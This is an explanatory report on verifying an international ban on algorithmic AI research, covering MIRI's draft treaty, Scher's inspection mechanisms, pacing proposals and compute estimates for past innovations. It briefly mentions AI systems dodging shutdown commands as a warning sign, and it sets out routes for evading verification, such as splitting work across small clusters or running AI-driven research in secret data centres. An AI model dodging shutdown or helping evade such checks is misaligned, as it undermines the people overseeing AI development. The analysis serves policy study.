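# Verifying compliance with a ban on algorithmic AI research

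## What a ban on algorithmic AI research would forbid, and what checking it means

A proposed ban on algorithmic AI research would forbid developing better methods for training AI systems. The ban is part of plans to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at almost every kind of thinking, until someone can show how to build it safely. Supporters fear that a superintelligence built too soon could wipe out humanity. A halt would begin with computer chips, because the largest training runs take many thousands of them and inspectors can find a building full of chips and count them. Research is harder to inspect because much of it happens on whiteboards and laptops, and experts disagree about whether anyone could tell that a government, a company or a lone researcher had stopped doing it.

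### Why a cap on computing power wears out

A training program repeatedly gives a model examples, compares the model's output with the right answer, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds) so that the next output is slightly better. The model's capability depends on three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. More compute allows a bigger model or more rounds of adjustment. Data is the set of examples, which includes web pages, books, code, worked solutions and, increasingly, text that other models wrote. Algorithms are the methods, such as the model's internal layout, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the way the work is divided among chips.

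Algorithmic progress means improvement in those methods, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or greater capability with the same compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that if governments control only compute, progress will continue through data and algorithms, so a durable halt has to address all three.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 800 units of compute to train with today's methods, and a treaty caps every training run at 100 units. If researchers keep publishing improvements that halve the compute the model needs each year, it will need 400 units after one year, 200 after two, and 100 after three. A developer could then train it openly and legally.

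The obvious fix is to lower the cap every year, but inspectors then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Suppose that breaking the first cap takes 8,000 chips running for a year, enough to fill a data centre. If the cap halves every year, then after ten years a cupboard could hold enough chips to break it, because fewer than eight would be needed for a year-long run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, supports this argument with historical figures. It estimates that past progress cut the compute needed roughly threefold each year, faster than the halving above, and concludes that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. MIRI doubts that anyone could police home computers and thinks nobody should. It also worries about sudden improvements, such as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language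 models), because they give inspectors little warning. An approach quite unlike today's neural networks might need so little compute from the start that a cap sized for neural networks would miss it.

The speed at which a compute cap would erode is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so a cap on training would also prevent some of the experiments that lead to better methods. If that effect were strong enough, the cap would achieve part of what a research ban is meant to achieve, but supporters of an explicit ban are unwilling to rely on this.

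### The rule that MIRI drafted

MIRI has written the most detailed version of such a rule, as part of a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. A technical body would coordinate inspections and update the definitions, under a council on which both countries would hold a veto.

Article IV of the draft bans training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run beforehand, give inspectors access to its code and data, wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use only techniques from an approved list. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. MIRI set the upper limit slightly below the state of the art in mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of about that standard, took three times the limit to train. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further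 training of existing models, because dozens of them already exceed the main limit and many are free to download.

Article V would require any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept at a declared site and monitored. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and one H100-equivalent is capacity for about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision, a compact number format common in AI work. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place or connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second.

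Someone with an unmonitored cluster within the chip limit could exceed the lower compute threshold quickly, but would take far longer to reach the forbidden one. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a lower-precision format, perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. MIRI describes all these numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

Research comes under Article VIII. It counts as restricted if it would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to check, and the article names four kinds:

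- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- ways of training on scattered chips outside monitored sites, or of getting round the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The list includes the chip items partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research for a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

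MIRI's own texts differ on how much to forbid. A broader version, *Article VIII*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It covers any improvement in the methods for making frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. It also adds a fifth category, research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The narrower wording requires an inspector to judge whether an improvement is significant or a saving is dramatic, which researchers often cannot tell about their own results until they have tried them on a large model. The broader wording removes the need for that judgement, but it also forbids a lot of ordinary engineering, since most work on AI software makes something a little more efficient.

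Under either text, officials would then sort restricted research into two classes, and could move the line between them as circumstances change. Controlled research may continue, but the state has to monitor it and open it to international review. Banned research has to stop, and states may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Scher uses "restricted research" for the banned class alone. That class is harder to check, because inspectors have to be confident that no such research is taking place, whereas with controlled research they check whether known work stays within its limits.

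Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* would require each state to have a domestic agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalises violations, and takes reports from people who make a forbidden discovery by accident. International officials could interview researchers, track where they work and their whereabouts, and place auditors inside risky organisations.

No government has backed the draft, and MIRI concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. The nearest official text is a pair of companion bills in the US Congress, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Both were still in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026). The bills would pause systems that take more than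 10^25 operations to train, ten times MIRI's ceiling, until a federal review process is running, and would ban superintelligence permanently. The ban would also cover systems with warning signs such as dodging shutdown commands or improving themselves recursively, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01 in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). These criteria concern a system's training compute and capabilities, and a list of forbidden research methods would go further.

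The United States and China so far have a channel for talking about AI and one narrow understanding on its military use. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Limits on research look a long way off, since Trump told the summit that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of the technology (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

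### Why knowledge is harder to inspect than warheads

Arms inspectors mostly look for physical objects. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stand at the gate of a former missile plant and weigh, or in some cases x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The International Atomic Energy Agency installs cameras and seals in nuclear facilities around the world. These methods work because centrifuges have a physical location and the uranium that goes through them can be weighed and recorded.

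A training method may be a few lines of code or a sentence. "Put the normalising step at the start of each layer instead of the end" is a complete instruction to anyone in the field, and a person who has read it can carry it past any checkpoint in memory. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure, which also makes them hard for an inspector to find. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but they can't verify that a method has been eliminated, because they can't confirm that researchers have forgotten it.

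A separate difficulty is that the same experiment can serve different purposes. A hospital group choosing a set-up for a model that reads medical notes might train two small language models that differ only in the rule for adjusting their parameters, then compare the results. A laboratory looking for a cheaper way to build a frontier model might run the same test with the same code on the same chips. The teams would differ only in how they used the result. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can measure the material's enrichment, which is higher for bombs. An experimental result has no comparable property that shows what it will be used for.

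However, inventing methods takes skilled people, and testing them usually takes chips. Scher notes that researchers also benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which leaves records that a search could find. Inspectors would therefore look for signs of this research activity. Scher still expects covert AI research to be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are the only input with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

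### Known actors and hidden ones

Scher defines verification as anything that gives one party better-justified confidence that another is following the rules. This definition is broader than the usual one in arms control because it includes measures that prevent violations as well as measures that gather information. It also makes verification a matter of degree, so a check that a clever cheater could evade may still be worth having.

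Scher considers three kinds of violator. The most formidable is a covert state project, like a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with excellent security and possibly its own hidden data centres. Outsiders may not know it exists. The second kind is established organisations that inspectors already know, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek or Prime Intellect, which are highly skilled and mostly law-abiding. The third is rogue academics and groups with little money, who may be acting out of ideology. He expects this third kind to make progress slowly or through some new paradigm, if they make any.

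How much help inspectors can expect from the host government depends on who is breaking the ban. A government that wants the agreement to hold has good reason to help catch rogue academics in its territory. It will often help with a company too, though it may be tempted to ignore the violation if the company's work is useful to the state. If the government runs the project itself, the police and the officials who grant access work for the violator.

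Monitoring a known organisation is cooperative, at least formally, because the organisation has accepted it as a condition of staying open. Inspectors know where to go, and they can read code, request records, place an auditor in the office and log what the chips are doing. They worry that they are seeing only part of the organisation's work. An unknown project has no known address and has not consented to inspection, so finding it falls largely to intelligence services, informants and police. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking a research ban. Eight target covert projects, 17 target declared organisations or declared chips, and three aim to keep dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading.

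A declared laboratory can build up a record of compliance over the years, as its logs match its chips and its staff give consistent accounts. But a search for a hidden project usually finds nothing, whether or not one exists. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its rival is running a hidden project, and its spies would catch such a project half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about one in nine. The government will also be unsure how often its spies would catch a project.

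A group that secretly finds a better training method will want a large cluster to exploit it, and an agreement like MIRI's would put almost all large clusters under monitoring. Scher thinks a review of the training code used on those clusters could catch the new method even if nobody had noticed the research behind it. A state with a big enough secret data centre could avoid that review, and he regards such data centres as the most difficult problem.

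## Three views on whether such a ban can be checked

Secret data centres also worry people who want much narrower rules than MIRI's. Writers on the subject fall into roughly three camps. Supporters of layered checks think that many imperfect checks, used together, could give governments enough assurance that forbidden research had stopped. Supporters of compute-only rules would regulate chips and large training runs but not ideas. Supporters of pacing would let research continue but limit how much computing power, or help from AI systems, companies may use for it. The camps overlap, since MIRI wants chip controls as well as a research ban, and some people who propose pacing would prefer a full halt.

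### Layered checks

Scher made the fullest case for layered checks in June 2026, in a workshop paper that his institute describes as early work. He doesn't claim that any single check would catch a determined cheater. He argues that the checks would have to cover few people, because he estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands can push frontier AI forward. He expects most of that work to stop if it became a crime and investors withdrew, leaving the checks to deal with whoever carried on. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

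Scher informally weighs costs and benefits to rank the mechanisms in each of his four groups. Among those aimed at covert projects, he puts whistleblowers and intelligence gathering first. He thinks they would work best, and governments already know how to run them. Others include interviews, search warrants under an international body, and sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret laboratory or as customers for chips. A few stings might deter many people, since a researcher who received an offer couldn't tell whether it was genuine. Scher also wants leaders to announce that joining a covert project is a serious offence even under orders. As a precedent, he cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA director, James Schlesinger, told employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter.

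Twelve mechanisms cover declared organisations, and of these Scher puts most faith in automation. An AI system would screen a laboratory's code and documents and pass on only findings that bear on compliance, so inspectors wouldn't have to read the company's secrets. Other mechanisms make violations harder to excuse. If laboratories must register their research plans in advance, a forbidden experiment means either that the authority wrongly approved it or that the laboratory bypassed the register, which is itself a flagrant violation. Researchers in sensitive posts might have to work in secured rooms without personal devices. If the agreement also covers chip design, inspectors could work with the few firms that sell design software and the few that make advanced chips.

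Five mechanisms concern how monitored chips are used. Besides the review of training code, they include reading what users and AI systems ask deployed models to do, and letting chips run only approved models. The closest precedent for approved-only chips is the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record. The remaining mechanisms are preventive. For example, an agreement could stop developers from building AI systems that are good at AI research by capping computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of research skill. Scher concedes that nobody can yet determine the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a low score may only mean that the testers missed some of them.

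Layered checks are appealing partly because several weak checks can together make detection likely. Suppose a declared laboratory faces four independent checks, each with a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation. A violation there has about a 24 per cent chance of escaping all four. Code review and chip monitoring would not reach a project in a secret data centre. If only whistleblowers and intelligence services could expose it, each with the same 30 per cent chance, it would escape about half the time. Real checks wouldn't be fully independent either, because a team loyal enough to keep quiet is probably also careful with its communications.

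Scher expects AI to make secret data centres even harder to deal with. At present a covert project needs both chips and human experts. Once AI systems can do most of the research, it needs only the chips, which could run both the experiments and the AI systems that think up ideas and write the code. Inspectors would then have fewer people to watch, and fewer people could reveal the project. However, Scher thinks close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

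He ends undecided, with "points favoring both optimism and pessimism". Interviews and signed statements of compliance are ready now, while checks on what chips are doing still need a lot of development. He gives no detection rate for any of the 28 mechanisms. He also doesn't settle which research would be illegal, although he acknowledges that this affects how easy forbidden experiments would be to spot. So the paper supports the fairly modest claim that governments would have many mechanisms to try, and that a known laboratory would have to get past several of them to cheat.

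Scher also warns that bad actors could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. People who prefer narrower rules see that danger as a reason to keep inspectors out of small-scale research altogether.

### Compute-only rules

Supporters of compute-only rules focus on what an inspector can count. Frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) regards this dependence as a significant source of leverage for restraining AI. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

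*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND research institute, gives the most detailed account of how to use that leverage. In this account, inspectors would have to confirm that each declared use of a large cluster was what its owner claimed, and that nobody was running a large cluster in secret. The paper describes six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services.

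Baker and colleagues think that each of the six layers, once fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat them all. They conclude that states could eventually be confident in the result, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet.

Baker and colleagues are confident only about verifying the use of thousands of chips for several months. They chose that scale so that inspectors wouldn't intrude on smaller activities, and they count the limit among their safeguards against abuse. Comparing two small models on a handful of chips falls far below it. They therefore don't address a research ban, and their work isn't evidence that one could or couldn't be verified.

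Carlsmith judges it "significantly harder" to restrain algorithmic progress than access to compute, because research is harder to monitor, verify and prevent, but he doesn't say it is impossible. He adds that the erosion of compute limits could shorten an agreement's life, especially between countries that expect each other to race ahead wherever inspectors can't see. This is a drawback of rules that cover only compute. Scher starts from much the same fact and concludes that governments should try to restrain research as well.

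Some people doubt that the United States could verify any halt. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, discussed this with Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Jeremie Harris said that the United States doesn't have the technology to be confident that China had stopped. He also called a treaty a non-starter, because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers, who had interviewed leading arms-control negotiators, expect no US–China treaty on AI if things continue as they are. Their doubt applies equally to limits on chips and limits on research, so it gives no reason to prefer either. They want the United States to get its enforcement tools ready before a disaster forces a deal.

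None of these writers goes so far as to claim that nobody could enforce a research ban. The best argument for that claim builds on a point that Baker and colleagues make about AI limits in general, which is that states may refuse limits they can't verify because a state that restrains itself while its rival cheats puts itself at a disadvantage. On that reasoning, a research clause could do harm even if most countries meant to keep it, because some might refuse to sign an agreement that they would have signed with a chip limit alone. The clause would also require inspectors to look into the notes and conversations of thousands of people, most of them doing nothing wrong. The argument depends on the checks catching too few cheaters to matter, and nobody has tested that for AI research.

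### Pacing

In mid-2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for such pacing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that most proposals since then restrict what companies put into research, such as compute, or how they do it, such as by using AI to automate the work.

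The most detailed scheme is in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70 per cent, to run models for outside customers, and another 25 per cent for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for improving its models. Its researchers could test any idea on those 5,000.

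AI Futures Project designed the scheme so that regulators would not have to separate safety research from capability research, a judgement it thinks they would get wrong. Companies know far more about their own research than a regulator does, and most projects will probably mix the two. The scheme would instead make companies publish the code and results from the safety chips, with limited exceptions. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay for the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of the safety experiments for fear of leaking it, making those experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, small enough to do little harm if a company used it all for capability research, and raise it once the rules worked.

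The requirement to serve customers has gaps too. A company could have a customer generate training data and send it back, or train on records of its customers' use. AI Futures Project would forbid both and place auditors inside companies to check. Even a requirement to spend 100 per cent of compute on customers, which amounts to a pause, wouldn't stop people from finding cheaper ways to run existing models. This kind of pacing slows algorithmic progress but doesn't end it.

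Accounting for where compute went is simpler for auditors than judging what an experiment was for. How much such audits slow progress depends on how much researchers need chips. If good ideas need only small experiments, 5,000 chips could support a great many of them. Scher says it isn't publicly established how much compute limits frontier research. AI Futures Project relies on its own model of AI progress, which is built on assumptions about the same question.

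Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would limit the use of AI in research instead. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a "speed limit" under which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next generation of frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the government could block models that passed them without matching improvements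 in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

AI Futures Project thinks this is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. Both estimates are medians of wide ranges from the group's model. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and he disagrees with Amodei about how promising it is to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. He would rather pause that research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

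Under a waiting period, auditors would also have to make some of the judgements that compute shares avoid. They would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks this is achievable with practice. But Amodei would exempt safety work, according to Diario TI, so auditors would again have to separate safety work from capability work. AI Futures Project would drop such exemptions if companies exploited them.

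Capability thresholds need a trustworthy measure of capability. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI published its own trend and asked other companies to do the same. Outsiders would need a way to repeat the measurement before a rule could be based on it.

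Paul Christiano's view is harder to classify. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he said that "we may need to slow down or stop development along the current trajectory". Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, summarises the advice as slowing down now, until security and governance are good enough for developers to brake later. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano that month, says more specifically in *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026) that Christiano thinks laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets.

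That pause has the same target as a research ban, but Christiano's reason for it is the risk of theft. If China stole a dangerous model or the methods behind it, a company that wanted to slow down might no longer be able to. Laboratories could begin such a pause without waiting for inspections of their rivals. The pause could also help a later ban, because fewer people outside the companies would know the best methods.

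A voluntary pause has another advantage. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) points out that a company can define the pause around its existing teams and work, which is much easier than agreeing on a common definition. The pause he describes might stop only frontier training runs or also small-scale capability research. Outside auditors could then check whether particular teams had stopped work, though a company might continue the same projects with the same people under another name.

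Pacing depends less than a treaty does on checking foreign rivals, at least at first. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, so the United States could slow down alone for a while. ChinaTalk puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind now, and estimates the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slowdown of several years would need an international deal. AI Futures Project says such a deal would require much stronger checks on hardware and a way to deal with chips outside the agreement. Amodei says agreements with authoritarian governments must address secret non-compliance, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. An international version of pacing would therefore also face the problem of secret data centres.

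### The questions that divide them

The three camps disagree partly about values, such as how much surveillance of researchers is acceptable. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on seven questions of fact.

1. What does forbidden research need? Compute shares slow research only if researchers need a lot of chips, and layered checks work better if they need clusters large enough to notice. If a few machines and a capable AI system are enough, supporters of compute-only rules are right that research is very hard to police, but their own limits would also wear out sooner.
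2. Can reviewers spot forbidden methods in training code? Scher relies on this both at declared laboratories and on large monitored clusters. AI Futures Project doubts that regulators can tell safety research from capability research, although it may be easier to recognise an unfamiliar method than to judge a researcher's purpose.
3. Can computing logs show that nobody ran a forbidden experiment? Baker and colleagues have plausible designs for checking thousands of chips over months. Pacing would need reliable totals for each kind of use, while a research ban would need evidence about experiments small enough to hide among ordinary work.
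4. Can testers detect a hidden improvement by comparing a model's capability with the compute its developer declared? Scher thinks that an unexplained gain could justify an investigation but couldn't prove a violation, because nobody can yet predict well how capable a given training run will make a model.
5. Would insiders report violations? Scher ranks whistleblowers among the best tools against covert projects. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.
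6. Could intelligence agencies find a project that nobody reports? Scher puts intelligence alongside whistleblowers at the top of his list, despite the small physical footprint of research.
7. How much undetected research could a ban tolerate? If restrictions cut research effort by 90 per cent, the ban might buy many years, provided that progress depends on the combined work of many people. It would buy much less if one small covert team could find the decisive improvement.

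## What forbidden research needs: chips, people and AI systems

A forbidden project would be easier to hide if it needed fewer chips and people. No ban exists yet, so nobody has observed a project trying to evade one. But researchers have estimated how much compute went into methods that companies already use, and they have begun to test whether small experiments are enough to tell good methods from bad ones.

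### The compute behind published methods

The most detailed figures come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement. He listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Developers had used them in Meta's Llama 3, in DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models on which those two built. Barnett picked these models because they were the strongest openly available ones when they came out and their developers had published a lot about how they trained them.

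For each innovation, he read the paper that introduced it and estimated how much compute its experiments took by adding up the training of every model in the paper, including any trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where he could. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips for all its experiments. The experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the machine had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

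Barnett then worked out how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have been possible if each team had been limited to about 10^21 FLOP, the compute OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Nine of the 36 took almost no total compute. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic, so the researchers could check that the result was as good without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips for a short time. For example, one method of dividing a model among chips ran on the equivalent of about 485 H100s.

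MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, or 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours. Excluding the nine innovations that took almost no compute, the experiments behind the median published innovation took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which these chips could perform in about two days. Chips seldom run at full speed, but even at half speed they could finish in about four days.

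Some of Barnett's estimates, with the time that 16 H100s would need at full speed:

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | changes the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | replaces the model's internal layout | 4.0 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | speeds up a calculation by using chip memory better | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |
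| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | saves memory by sharing stored values | 1.9 × 10^21 | 34 hours |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | divides the model into specialist parts and uses a few at a time | 1.2 × 10^23 | 87 days |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | compresses what the model stores about earlier words | 1.6 × 10^23 | 114 days |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | trains the model to predict several words at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | 282 days |

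Chip capacity would have been a problem for fewer of the innovations. Barnett could estimate the capacity needed for 23 of them, and 15 of those fit within the draft's limit of 16 H100s. The other eight are nearly all techniques for training very large models, which a small hidden cluster wouldn't do. A large secret data centre could use them, but it would also have the chips to test them.

### Why a day or two may be too little

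The innovations from 2024 took much more compute than the rest. Barnett lists eight, with a median of about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s would take about three months to perform. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The capacity of the researchers' chips grew about 2.1-fold a year. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. Barnett has no figure for chip capacity for any of the 2024 innovations, so his finding about eight H100s comes entirely from older work.

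If these trends continue, he expects the median innovation in 2028 to take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need two years to do that much arithmetic. He thinks caps at these levels might start to slow research at that point.

The newer methods may not have needed so much compute. A company with thousands of chips has little reason to limit how much it uses for a test. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments, drop weak ideas sooner and turn to methods that suit small models. His numbers show how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful, and a hidden team might manage with much less.

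Barnett's totals also leave out much of the computing that researchers used. Papers mostly report the experiments that worked, so the totals miss the failures, as well as the earlier work that led to a method and the later papers that confirmed it on bigger models. If a team tries ten ideas that fail for every one that works, and each takes the same amount of computing to test, a method that seems to need two days of computing would need about three weeks. His list also excludes anything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.

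The most serious gap is post-training, the further training that teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions, use tools or work through long problems. In mid-2025, when Barnett was writing, post-training usually took much less compute than pre-training, and he thought post-training experiments might also need less. He warned that this could change as companies put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to success.

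Some of that research now takes a lot of computing power. The experiments in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took about 61,000 H100-hours, equivalent to running 16 H100s for 159 days. About half of those hours went into 324 runs, which tested each version of the set-up three times. The researchers were looking for general laws, which takes more runs than testing whether one technique works. Failed runs and pilots took only about 1,000 hours, but a team looking for a new method would probably have more failures.

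A hidden project could finish sooner by using more than one cluster. The draft's limit applies to each group of chips, and hundreds of separate runs don't have to share a building. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could finish 61,000 H100-hours of work in 16 days, on about $5 million of chips at 2025 prices. This would break the spirit of the agreement, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters belonged to the same project. Each extra cluster would also mean more purchases and probably more people who knew about the project.

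### Whether small experiments give the right answer

A test on a small model is useful only if the result also holds for a large one. According to Scher, Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly.

In October, a Meta team tested how well small-scale results hold up at larger scale for systems that rank videos (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovered, Not Designed*). An AI system searched for better designs on small datasets, and the team retrained 60 of the best on a larger dataset. Only 11 succeeded. When the team kept only designs that also held up on several other small datasets, 18 out of 60 succeeded. Ranking systems differ from language models, so the success rate for language models could be higher or lower.

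*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines the opposite mistake of missing a method because its benefits only become clear at scale. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to account for this gain by swapping individual components of a small Transformer, such as its rule for adjusting parameters or its way of tracking word order. After each swap, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word.

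The tested changes saved less than a factor of ten in total. Estimates based on other papers suggest that the untested changes would save less than another factor of ten. Together, these savings explain less than a factor of 100 at small scale, leaving at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

They found much of it by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes a better model.

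Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical training budget in 2023. At that scale, an early Transformer would need about 352 times less compute than an LSTM. A better balance between model size and data, along with the smaller changes, brought the total reduction to about 3,360 times. Most of this is extrapolated from tiny models, and more careful tuning of the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't test reinforcement learning or anything introduced after 2023.

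They concluded that a shortage of compute could keep researchers from discovering methods as well as from benefiting from them. Someone with few chips might try an excellent idea, see an ordinary result and abandon it.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that tests on small models can understate how well a method works in larger ones. They tested two methods meant to improve the efficiency of attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each word to the others. In a model of about 50 million parameters, one was about half as efficient as the standard method and the other about two-thirds as efficient. In a model of 110 million parameters, both were nearly as efficient as the standard method. Small tests could also overstate a benefit, as when a combination of three other techniques made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient to train but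 the larger one only 1.8 times. The team stopped every run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full training, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

Sanderson and colleagues emphasise what a team with few chips could still achieve, and say hardware limits can't stop all progress. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute might slow progress substantially. Their results are compatible, because both teams find a few modest improvements that work at any scale and larger ones that depend on scale.

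Neither result is much reassurance about a secret cluster of 16 H100s, which isn't small by the standards of these experiments. It could perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in under ten days, reaching the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage in the hundreds. The Transformer's inventors used the equivalent of only 42 minutes on such a cluster, and their model already beat its rivals. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the best earlier system for translating English into French took more than 20 times as much compute as the basic Transformer. A small group could therefore have found the Transformer, the clearest example of a method that improves with scale.

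The evidence is stronger against methods that help only in very large models. Sanderson and colleagues put the greatest benefits of mixture-of-experts designs, such as DeepSeekMoE, above 10^23 FLOP. To confirm such a benefit, a team would have to train one model with the new method and one without it. Two runs of 10^23 FLOP would take 16 H100s about five months, and the team would have answered only one question.

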